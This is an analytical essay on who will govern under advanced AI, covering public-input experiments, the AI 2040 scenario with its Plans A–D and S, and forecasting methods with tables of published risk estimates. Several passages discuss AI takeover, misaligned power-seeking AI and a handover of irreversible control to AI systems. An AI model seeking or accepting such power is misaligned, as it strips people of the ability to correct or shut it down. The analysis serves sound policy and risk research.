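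Spreading a dangerous capability can end badly even if nearly everyone is careful. Suppose four laboratories have a model that could help someone make a pandemic virus, and each has a one in 1,000 chance every year of letting it be misused. The yearly chance of a disaster is about 0.4 per cent. If 100,000 organisations have the model and each is 100 times less likely than the laboratories to let it be misused, the yearly chance rises to about 63 per cent.

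The numbers are invented, and they leave out the vaccines and filters that some of those 100,000 organisations would build. But defenders have to succeed every time, and some kinds of damage happen faster than anyone can repair them. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a technology ever let small groups easily cause mass destruction, civilisation would probably need far more intensive policing or global government to survive.

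Unregulated decentralisation could also fail without a disaster. Thousands of competing companies would each have a reason to replace people with AI because their rivals were doing so. People could gradually lose influence, as Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though no company would end up in charge.

Decentralisation therefore needs some rules, but it may not need many. A legislature could leave most models alone, require screening for the few that could help with mass killing, and make companies pay for the harm their systems cause.

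### Experiments in public input

Since 2023, several companies and governments have asked samples of the public what the rules for AI should be. The participants did the work well, but hardly any of the organisers promised to follow the participants' recommendations.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans how a chatbot should behave. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers kept the statements that had support across opinion groups and turned them into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written. A model trained on the public version was as good at language and maths as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed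 less social bias on a standard test.

The public's answers were not binding on Anthropic. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added only one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it published a new, much longer constitution written mainly by its own staff.

In Taiwan, a citizens' assembly on AI was followed by a law that companies had to obey. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random people and, from those who replied, chose about 450 who reflected the population. They met online in small groups to discuss AI and false information, including the fake celebrity endorsements that fraudsters were using in online advertisements. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required platforms to identify advertisers and remove scams or face fines. The legislature could have ignored the assembly,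 and it might have passed the law anyway because the scams were so unpopular.

In *Science* in 2024, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and meant to make good discussions easier to run with large numbers of people. Small groups in Britain wrote down their views on questions such as lowering the voting age. One model drafted several statements that the group might endorse, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system picked the winner of this simulated vote and revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

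This is useful evidence that AI could help large numbers of people find common ground. But the discussions were not used to make any decisions. If they were, whoever trained the mediator would have enormous influence. A government that wanted a particular answer could bias the drafts slightly towards it and let citizens believe they had written the result.

The 2025 exercises reached more countries. The Collective Intelligence Project ran its Global Dialogues with roughly 1,000 people a round from around 70 countries. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together hundreds of Americans and Indians to discuss AI agents, in an exercise sponsored by a group of technology companies. OpenAI asked over 1,000 people worldwide to compare possible answers from its models, then checked their preferences against its own rules for model behaviour. OpenAI chose which of the rules people disagreed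 with to change, and it left some as they were.

These exercises lacked a body with legal power that had to respond. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had such a body. Its members recommended a constitutional change in 2017, the government put the question to a referendum, and two-thirds of voters approved it in 2018. More participants would not fix the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 people already measures opinion to within about three percentage points. Forecasters would learn more about public control from a citizens' assembly on AI whose recommendations were guaranteed a vote in parliament than from a consultation with a million people.

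### The plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is the most detailed published account of how AI development could go well. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that superintelligence should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the scenario year by year.

| Year | What happens | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the American election | Voters choose a president willing to restrain American companies |
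| 2029 | The United States proposes a slowdown, China accepts, and all new training pauses | Both prefer a verified tie to a race, and each can find nearly all of the other's AI chips |
| 2030 | Research resumes in public, and companies in many countries begin to catch up | Governments can agree on which research to forbid |
| 2034 | Each side can destroy the other's new computing capacity | Neither uses this power for some other advantage |
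| 2035 | Development pauses at the level of top human experts | Secret projects stay behind, and governments resist the profits of going further |
| 2040 | Regulators allow a careful move to superintelligence | Alignment research has succeeded, and people can tell that it has |

The deal focuses on chips because they are much harder to hide than software. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare the chips they have bought and sold, and inspectors visit. The first declarations come from companies that have bought more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents", a unit of computing power based on a leading Nvidia chip from 2022. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents.

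In the scenario, about 1 per cent of chips go untraced, and satellite images later reveal half of them. The missing half a per cent comes to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, 14 times what xAI's Colossus data centre had when it opened in 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that a secret project with about 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason the plan doesn't last for 50 years.

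Once research resumes, companies have to publish how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. This lets rival companies and outside auditors look for hidden loyalties in the models, and it helps dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Governments push companies to rely more on bigger data centres than on cleverer algorithms, because people can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once it has spread.

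"Mutually assured compute destruction" is meant to stop China and the United States from cheating on a deal. China would build its new data centres in Canada, where American forces could quickly reach them, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own machines before the other could capture them. Rodriguez and Cox quote Kokotajlo as saying that a broken deal would otherwise restart the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power.

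A citizens' dividend then replaces lost wages. Fees on computing power and robots pay every American adult $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million by 2035, according to Hamamoto. People elsewhere get an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 by 2035, so the American payment grows from about 38 times theirs to 111 times. AI Futures Project calls this gap a concession to political reality. These sums depend on economic growth of about 50 per cent in 2032 alone. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic scenario included such growth, and he has a strong case. Much slower growth would shrink the dividend, but AI would probably also be taking jobs more slowly.

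Of the three aims, the plan does most for wealth, at least for Americans. It gives people access to powerful AI but bans advanced open-weight models, so they have to use someone else's computers. It covers voice least. Publishing the research would help voters see what was happening, but the plan relies on existing governments to act on what voters want.

### Objections to the deal

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between governments. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't. So the American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other on the phone until Xi gives way, which is the sort of bargaining that treaties usually exist to replace.

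Destroying computers is also a poor substitute for a procedure. The essayist adds in a later comment that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas evidence of dangerous AI research might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A country that depended less on AI than its rival might also start the destruction on purpose. In a reply on the same page, AI Futures Project accepts that a better structure would improve the plan, but maintains that open research and mutual destruction of computers would be better than the present situation even without one. That is plausible while both governments want the deal, but less convincing once one of them has changed its mind.

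*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues more generally that inspectors can find out whether a country has broken the rules, but can't give it a reason to keep following them after a change of leader or a shift in the balance of power. The deal has to last about 11 years. If it had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 per cent chance of lasting that long. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would be 31 per cent.

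China might not sign in the first place. The plan assumes that China is behind and knows it, but according to the critical essay, the American lead is perhaps eight months, and China leads in robots, batteries and electricity. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that the US government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. Many voters might like a takeover, and it would put the most powerful AI under one president's control.

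Ramez Naam objects to the controls themselves. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as accepting that the plan's intentions are anti-authoritarian but calling its proposals profoundly authoritarian. The limits on private use of AI give him some support. According to the critical essay, companies could run up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide under a firm promise to keep no record of what customers ask. The limit for computing without that promise is 100 billion, a million times higher, so governments could read nearly everything in a society that relies on AI for most of what it does.

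AI Futures Project answers that surveillance would be worse under the alternatives it considers, except possibly a complete halt to frontier development. It adds that Plan A would still work with far more private use and without the ban on open-weight models. If that is right, a legislature should insist on both changes before ratifying anything. A commenter on the essay explains that they would not come automatically, because for any plan that spreads power, there is a similar plan that leaves more of it with the people in charge, who also do the negotiating.

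### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with other choices the United States could make in 2029. The plan names come from Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), which ranked plans by how much political will they needed. The table gives Hamamoto's summary of the estimates. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, supplied the middle three columns, and the last column shows the range across five authors.

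| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI and spends the extra time on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
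| C | Leaves the leading company to spend some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
| S | Halts frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

All five authors think Plan D is the most likely. If Plan A has a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and a 42 per cent chance of leading to a great future if it does, the chance of both is about 1 to 6 per cent. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, so the ranking of the plans is more useful than any one figure.

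Even under Plan A, the probability of avoiding an AI takeover is 30 percentage points higher than the probability of reaching a great future. Some of that difference presumably comes from futures in which people keep control of AI but a few of them use it to rule the rest.

Plan B is the worst for democratic control if it succeeds. It merges the main American laboratories into one project that ultimately answers to the president, which removes the rival companies that could expose or resist him. It also risks a war. Under Plan D, several companies race, and whoever builds obedient superintelligence first would be strongly tempted to use it to take power. Plan C has the same weakness but allows a few more months for safety research.

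Plan S is a more serious competitor. Under it, governments ban large training runs and research into better algorithms, but let existing models keep running. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks a shutdown has a real chance and doubts that Plan A would work as written. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic, but expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade and the race to restart with less safety research done.

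Plan S has an advantage for democratic control that the table omits. AI would stay close to its present level, so most people would keep their jobs and rulers would still need them. In Plan A, only 17 per cent of people have jobs in 2038, and voters there would have to protect their rights without being able to threaten an effective strike. However, Plan S needs a powerful enforcer, as does Barnett and Scher's off switch.

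### The handover in 2040

Critics of *AI 2040* object that its happy ending gives AI control of the world. Alexander describes a government in which AI systems get the "sovereignty layer", including control of nuclear weapons, so that nobody can start a war or break the deal. People keep the "policy layer" and make the day-to-day decisions. Hamamoto's summary goes further and says that AI would by then control so many institutions and machines that people could no longer shut them all down.

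Until the handover, the scenario's United States has democratic control that later voters can revise. The handover moves the scenario out of the reversible half of the outcome grid, because nobody can take back the powers given to the AI systems. Its new place in the grid depends on how much those systems can veto. If they only prevent nuclear war and the seizure of power, and elections decide everything else, the result is a democratic settlement that no later majority can change. That classification seems to fit Alexander's description best.

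In Alexander's account, China's paramount leader also keeps control of day-to-day decisions. If aligned AI systems stopped coups there as well, they would protect him from the generals and party colleagues who might otherwise remove him, and China would be under the permanent rule of a few. The same handover could therefore make permanent whichever political system a country has in 2039, whether democracy or dictatorship.

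All of this assumes that alignment has worked. If it has failed, the outcome is permanent rule by AI, though a judge in 2040 might see no difference because the AI systems would still be letting ministers govern.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the scenario, wanted a slower handover, and Mowshowitz writes that he and its authors would too. The scenario goes from the first signs of trust in 2039 to the handover in 2040, which is barely enough time for one election. Governments could follow the rest of the plan and leave out the handover. Alexander says that the AI systems should have until 2100 to prepare for superintelligence if they need it, and Kokotajlo allows the pause to continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved. Waiting is risky because the deal could collapse or a secret project could catch up, but it might be possible to correct a mistaken decision to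 wait.

### A route without a grand agreement

Democratic control might also survive without a treaty or a single plan. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best argument for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and they reject the view of it as a new species that people must contain.

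"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between advances in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and the adoption of those products. Adoption is slow because people and organisations have to change. Factory owners had electric power in the 1880s but took about 40 years to get its full benefit, since they first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals and courts have even more reason to be careful with AI, because their mistakes can ruin lives. CFG's slow scenario includes the same obstacles, with companies having to customise AI, review its security and train their staff.

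Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI, with more and more jobs consisting of telling it what to do and checking that it did it. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, arguing that these would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies whose safeguards might fail. They prefer to strengthen defences where attacks happen, for example with email filters that catch AI-written fraud.

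A country might reach democratised control of AI by correcting mistakes as they occur, without anyone involved needing an opinion on superintelligence. In one hypothetical case, a welfare office tries an AI system in 2028, and it wrongly stops 6,000 people's benefits. A tribunal orders repayment, journalists find out which company sold the system, and parliament passes a law requiring a human decision on every cut. A rival company then wins the contract with software that gives reasons officials can check. By 2040 AI does a lot of the office's work, and the office has spent 12 years correcting mistakes.

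In Australia and the Netherlands, courts, journalists and legislators have stopped harmful systems, though it took them years. Competition also helps. Several companies are near the frontier, so a government can replace a supplier that misbehaves, and each company has a reason to expose its rivals' failures.

National laws could slow the leading companies without China's agreement, and in August 2026 AI Futures Project suggested starting with such laws. Hamamoto lists its proposals, which include requiring companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their computing power to serve outside customers, and letting them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Kokotajlo argues that American limits would slow China too, because much Chinese progress builds on American models.

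### What would break this route

The protection that slow adoption gives the public doesn't extend to AI companies, which are the quickest adopters of their own technology. They don't need a hospital's approval to use a model for research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that it would be much better if these companies automated other jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite. If automated research gave one company a large enough lead to make its rivals irrelevant, careful adoption everywhere else would not help much. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that experiments and real-world testing limit research as well. How much they limit it matters more to this route than the courts do.

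Governments may also adopt AI fastest in the areas the public can see least. Benefits claimants can complain about decisions and take them to a tribunal, but intelligence agencies face neither check. A country could spend ten years debating AI in schools while its police and army come to depend on a single AI supplier.

Courts might be too slow. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law. He ordered remedies in September 2025 but didn't make Google sell its browser. A similar case against an AI company that began in 2030 might end in 2035, by which time the evidence would describe products no longer in use.

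A sudden attack could end the gradual approach. Better email filters and faster vaccines reduce the damage, but frightened voters might still accept emergency powers that last for years. Even without an attack, the extra years gained from a gradual approach help only if people use them to pass protections while officials still have to listen to them.

The two routes rest on different guesses about how fast AI will advance. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says he doesn't know which guess is right. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he suggests agreeing in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, that would make everyone much more open to a slowdown. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to such an agreement, since people have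 rushed past earlier warning signs without much thought.

A legislature could make limits on AI development automatic. A law passed in a calm year could cap the computing power that companies use to automate AI research, with the cap taking effect as soon as an independent body reports that a specified threshold has been crossed. Companies would then have to win a public vote to lift the cap.

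## Putting probabilities on the outcomes

To estimate the probability of permanent rule by a few people, a forecaster can count how often something similar has happened (a base rate), break the outcome into steps and multiply their conditional probabilities, or ask people whose judgement seems good (an expert or panel forecast). All three methods work better for outcomes that people could still reverse than for permanent ones.

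### Base rates

Forecasters can draw on many past cases to estimate the chance of authoritarian rule that could still fall. If democracies turn into autocracies at a rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance that a given democracy does so within 14 years is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is about 1.4 per cent.

The choice between those rates depends on which countries count as similar. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors found in the 1990s that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. That would suggest a rate near zero for Germany or the United States, but V-Dem has since reclassified Hungary, which is well above that income level, as an autocracy.

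In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate the problem of choosing a reference class with an example from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has studied forecasters since the 1980s. No country had left the euro by 2015, so a Greek exit looked unique, but it could also count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each class would give a different base rate.

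No autocracy is known to be permanent, including the 280 that Geddes and colleagues traced. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has happened s times in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no permanent cases in 280, the chance that the next autocracy will be permanent is 1 in 282, or about 0.35 per cent. This estimate would be sensible if the next autocracy were like the others, but people worry that AI might make it different. The blogger titotal makes a similar point about deaths from AI in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through the deaths so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would be based on today's technology rather than the technology people fear.

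### A chain for permanent rule by a few

A chain can take account of what AI changes. Suppose that permanent rule by a few people in one country requires four steps:

1. By 2040, AI can do most of the state's work.
2. If so, control of that AI stays with a few people.
3. If both are true, elections, courts and other checks fail to stop those people from ruling.
4. If all three are true, their rule becomes entrenched.

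The probability of the outcome is the product of the four. The inputs below are invented.

| Forecaster | AI can do the work | A few control it | Checks fail | Rule is entrenched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24% |
| Worried | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 18.9% |

The worried forecaster's overall estimate is 79 times the sceptic's, although they differ by at most a factor of 4.5 on any one step. Changing one input at a time in the middle forecaster's chain shows which step matters most.

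| Input changed | Result with the sceptic's number | Result with the worried number |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do the work | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| A few control it | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| Checks fail | 2.4% | 6.0% |
| Rule is entrenched | 1.9% | 6.7% |

The first input contributes most to the spread between the forecasts, followed by entrenchment. The highest and lowest forecasters may well come to agree on the first input, because companies and researchers publish new measurements of AI capability every month. Their results would still differ by a factor of 17.5 because of the other three inputs. Evidence about entrenchment is particularly scarce, and the middle forecaster's 0.5 may be far too high. 80,000 Hours used 5 per cent for a comparable step in its estimate for stable totalitarianism, which would reduce the middle forecaster's result to about 0.5 per cent.

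Each input has to be the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have already happened. The general rate at which courts fail is too low an estimate for the third step, because these courts face rulers whose AI can replace the officials who would normally carry out a judgment.

The inputs also depend on the country. In an autocracy, a few people already rule and most checks have failed. With 0.9 for the second and third steps and the middle forecaster's other numbers, the chain gives 24 per cent. A forecast that at least one major power will be under permanent rule by a few should therefore be a good deal higher than a forecast for a particular democracy.

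Splitting an outcome into more steps usually lowers its estimated probability, partly because people are reluctant to give any uncertain step a probability as high as 0.95. A forecaster can test for this by also estimating the outcome directly and then asking why the two estimates differ.

The best-known chain of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He asked whether, by 2070, it would be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, whether people would have strong incentives to build them, and whether aligned ones would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still looked attractive. He then asked whether some misaligned systems would seek power, whether this would disempower all of humanity, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. His chain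 gave a probability of about 5 per cent. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent, which suggests that the original inputs had little support.

### Adding the other routes

A chain of premises covers only one route to an outcome. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* said Carlsmith would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for disasters that didn't fit his premises. The commenter still thought that about 95 per cent confidence in avoiding such a disaster until 2070 was too high.

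The four-step chain leaves out a junta that keeps human police but uses AI to watch them, and a foreign power that installs a client government and guards that government with its own machines. The total probability of permanent rule by a few should include both cases. A forecast of permanent algorithmic rule in the wider sense must also include rule by AI systems that nobody controls.

If three routes have chances of 4.8, 3 and 2 per cent and no two can happen together, the chance of at least one is 9.8 per cent. If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.952 × 0.97 × 0.98), or 9.5 per cent. The difference is small, so with low probabilities, including every serious route matters much more than working out exactly how they overlap.

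Combining several people's chains is harder. The three invented forecasters' answers average 8 per cent, but averaging their inputs before multiplying gives only 4.2 per cent. The second method misleads because it ignores that the worried forecaster is worried about every step. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates warns that averages can also mislead when the inputs to a chain span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 1.6 per cent, and he thought the true risk was more likely than not below 3 per cent.

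Someone who thinks the three forecasters are equally likely to be right should still bet as if the chance were 8 per cent, the average of their estimates. But anyone using that average should know that nearly four-fifths of it comes from one forecaster.

### Putting published figures on the same footing

Many published probabilities depend on conditions that readers may doubt. For example, nonplus gives a 23 per cent probability of control by fewer than 25 people, assuming superintelligence this century and solved alignment. Suppose a reader gives the first condition a probability of 0.5, and the second a probability of 0.6 if the first is met. The probability that both conditions are met and fewer than 25 people have control is then 0.23 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 6.9 per cent.

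That covers only the futures in which both conditions hold. If X is rule by fewer than 25 people and C is the two conditions together, the full formula is:

P(X) = P(X | C) × P(C) + P(X | not C) × P(not C)

C has a probability of 0.3 here, so nonplus's estimate leaves out futures with a combined probability of 70 per cent. If X had a 1 per cent chance in those futures, X's total probability would rise from 6.9 to 7.6 per cent.

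The 2040 deadline lowers the probability again. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge work by 2034. His median estimate is that AI will take another four years to become smarter than top human geniuses in 90 per cent of fields, which points to the late 2030s. On those dates, a probability of 0.5 is about right for superintelligence by 2040 but too low for the whole century. A small group would then still have to take control. If a third of the takeovers in the 6.9 per cent were complete by 2040, the probability would fall to 2.3 per cent.

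This 2.3 per cent is the probability that a very small group controls the whole world, while the middle forecaster's 4.8 per cent is the probability that a few people rule one country, so the two figures do not contradict each other.

### Other published estimates

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade is greater than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* reports that members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 10 to 30 per cent.

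The post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* addresses the question of who governs more directly. It puts the probability that society is by default heading for stable autocracy above 50 per cent. In its simulation, the time to prevent this runs out around 2027, because AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond. The author expects to be wrong in specific ways and invites criticism of the model's assumptions. The simulation can show what follows from those assumptions, but the probability estimate also depends on how likely they are to be true.

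The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most elaborate panel exercise on extinction risk. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records on shorter-term questions) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Horizon | Condition | Method |
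|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus | Fewer than 25 people control the future | 23% | No date | Superintelligence this century and solved alignment | Gut estimates and a simple model |
| 80,000 Hours | Stable totalitarianism | About 0.3% | Next century | None | Three-step chain |
| Caplan | Totalitarian world government that lasts 1,000 years | 5% | Begins within 1,000 years | None | Personal judgement |
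| *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* | Stable autocracy | Over 50% | No date | Present course continues | Personal judgement and a simulation |
| Christiano and Wiblin | AI takeover | About 50% | No date | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | Christiano's personal judgement |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | About 5%, later over 10% | 2070 | None | Six-step chain |
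| Hubinger, in the Los Angeles Times | Human extinction from AI | Over 10% | Ten years | None stated | None stated |
| AI Futures Project members, in Qubit | Extinction from misaligned AI | 10–30% | None stated | None stated | Team members' estimates |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 3% (median) | 2100 | None | Panel |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 0.38% (median) | 2100 | None | Panel |

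Both panel figures concern extinction, while the figures for authoritarian rule come from individuals and one charity. None of the estimates gives the chance that the public will keep the final say. Forecasters can't work it out by subtracting the probabilities of the disasters from 100 per cent, because the remainder includes outcomes in which ordinary autocracies rule but could still fall.

Panels might be more useful for estimating the inputs to a chain than its final answer. Kokotajlo recently asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40 of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were three months and a third of the lead, according to Qubit. A show of hands in one room is a weak survey, but the questions bear directly on whether a few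 people would control the best AI, and the answers could later be checked against events.

### Errors in judging scenarios

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. They asked one group how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for both events and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). The invasion made the suspension easier to believe because it gave people a reason for it.

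Someone who has just read a detailed story of an AI takeover should first estimate the probability of the broad outcome, then estimate how much of that probability the story accounts for.

Considering more stories can inflate probability estimates. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described exercises in which experts worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. When they judged the possibilities separately, their probabilities added up to more than 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this, probably because they could imagine how each story might come true.

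Tetlock guarded against this problem in his main set of questions. *Expert Political Judgment* explains that participants rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings meant to total 10. A forecaster can do the same with the six outcomes for one country. The first column of invented numbers below shows what might happen if the forecaster considered each outcome separately.

| Outcome in 2040 | Judged separately | Scaled to 100 |
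|---|---|---|
| Democratic control that voters can revise | 60% | 37.5% |
| Democratic settlement that nobody can change | 5% | 3.1% |
| Authoritarian rule that could still fall | 40% | 25% |
| Permanent rule by a few | 20% | 12.5% |
| Government by AI that people could take back | 20% | 12.5% |
| Permanent rule by AI | 15% | 9.4% |
| Total | 160% | 100% |

Scaling the probabilities to total 100% assumes that the forecaster has exaggerated each one by the same proportion. The probabilities of vivid outcomes are probably more exaggerated than those of dull ones. It would be better to start again by dividing 100 points among the outcomes, taking a point from one for every point added to another.

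### How 25-year political forecasts have fared

*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would become nuclear powers, but not at predicting which countries' borders would change.

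The researchers mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and everyone else 0.057. On borders, the scores were 0.097 and 0.092.

When specialists on nuclear weapons gave a country a better than even chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the other forecasters, so they were not just raising more alarms. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, about two and a half times as fast for forecasts about borders as for those about nuclear weapons. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially at 25 years.

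This is better than many sceptics expected, but Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. Its 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 spent about a minute on each country. They could only answer in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65 per cent of their answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was fairly calm.

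Forecasting who governs in 2040 involves both kinds of question. A robot army resembles a nuclear programme because it takes years to build, needs scarce equipment and leaves signs that outsiders can look for. Predicting whether judges will resist or an army will split is more like predicting the outcome of a border dispute. Specialists' estimates therefore probably deserve more weight on the first two steps of the chain than on the last two, though AI may be changing too fast for the comparison with nuclear programmes to hold.

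The study also found that people misjudged how risk builds up over time. When forecasters put the risk in the first five years at 10 per cent or more, most raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The nuclear specialists came closest to getting this right.

A forecaster's good record may be weak evidence of how well they can predict a disaster that hasn't happened. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11 per cent on average, while the others said 18 per cent. No war came, so the specialists scored better, but a war would have reversed the ranking. For catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f occurs, with lower scores being better. If permanent rule by a few came about, a forecaster who had given it 1 per cent would score 4.6 and one who had given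 it 10 per cent would score 2.3. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which penalises the first only a little more than the second.

Scoring a forecast also depends on reliable data about the outcome, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy points out that people may stop collecting such data after the forecast is made. This is a particular danger for forecasts about autocracy, because a regime that closes its courts to reporters will make it harder to tell whether the courts still work.

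### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should disregard probabilities of extinction from AI. They published their argument in 2024, and their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reissued it in October 2026. They say that no past event is similar enough to give a base rate, and that nobody has a theory good enough to work out the probability step by step. Astronomers can do this for large asteroid strikes, using physics and data from thousands of small impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore regard estimates of AI extinction as guesses, and the guesses vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

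They also doubt that track records can show whom to believe. A forecaster who knew the true probability of everything but never gave a number below 1 per cent would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. They calculate that detecting this error would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They suspect that estimates are too high in practice, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to work on AI safety or take up forecasting.

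Their deeper concern is political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and stating an expert's hunch as a percentage doesn't make it such a reason.

This argument applies strongly to permanent rule, which has no precedents either. It applies much less to authoritarian rule that could still fall, because forecasters can study hundreds of autocracies and failed democracies. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction in the reissued essay. They say putting numbers on forecasts is generally good, and note that Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that does so.

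Molly Hickman, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She argues that they let people see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that governments can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. The example of the imaginary forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent is a good objection to her argument when the disputed risk is tiny. It is weaker when someone claims a 20 per cent risk within ten years, because that person should also expect visible changes in the next two or three, which others can check for.

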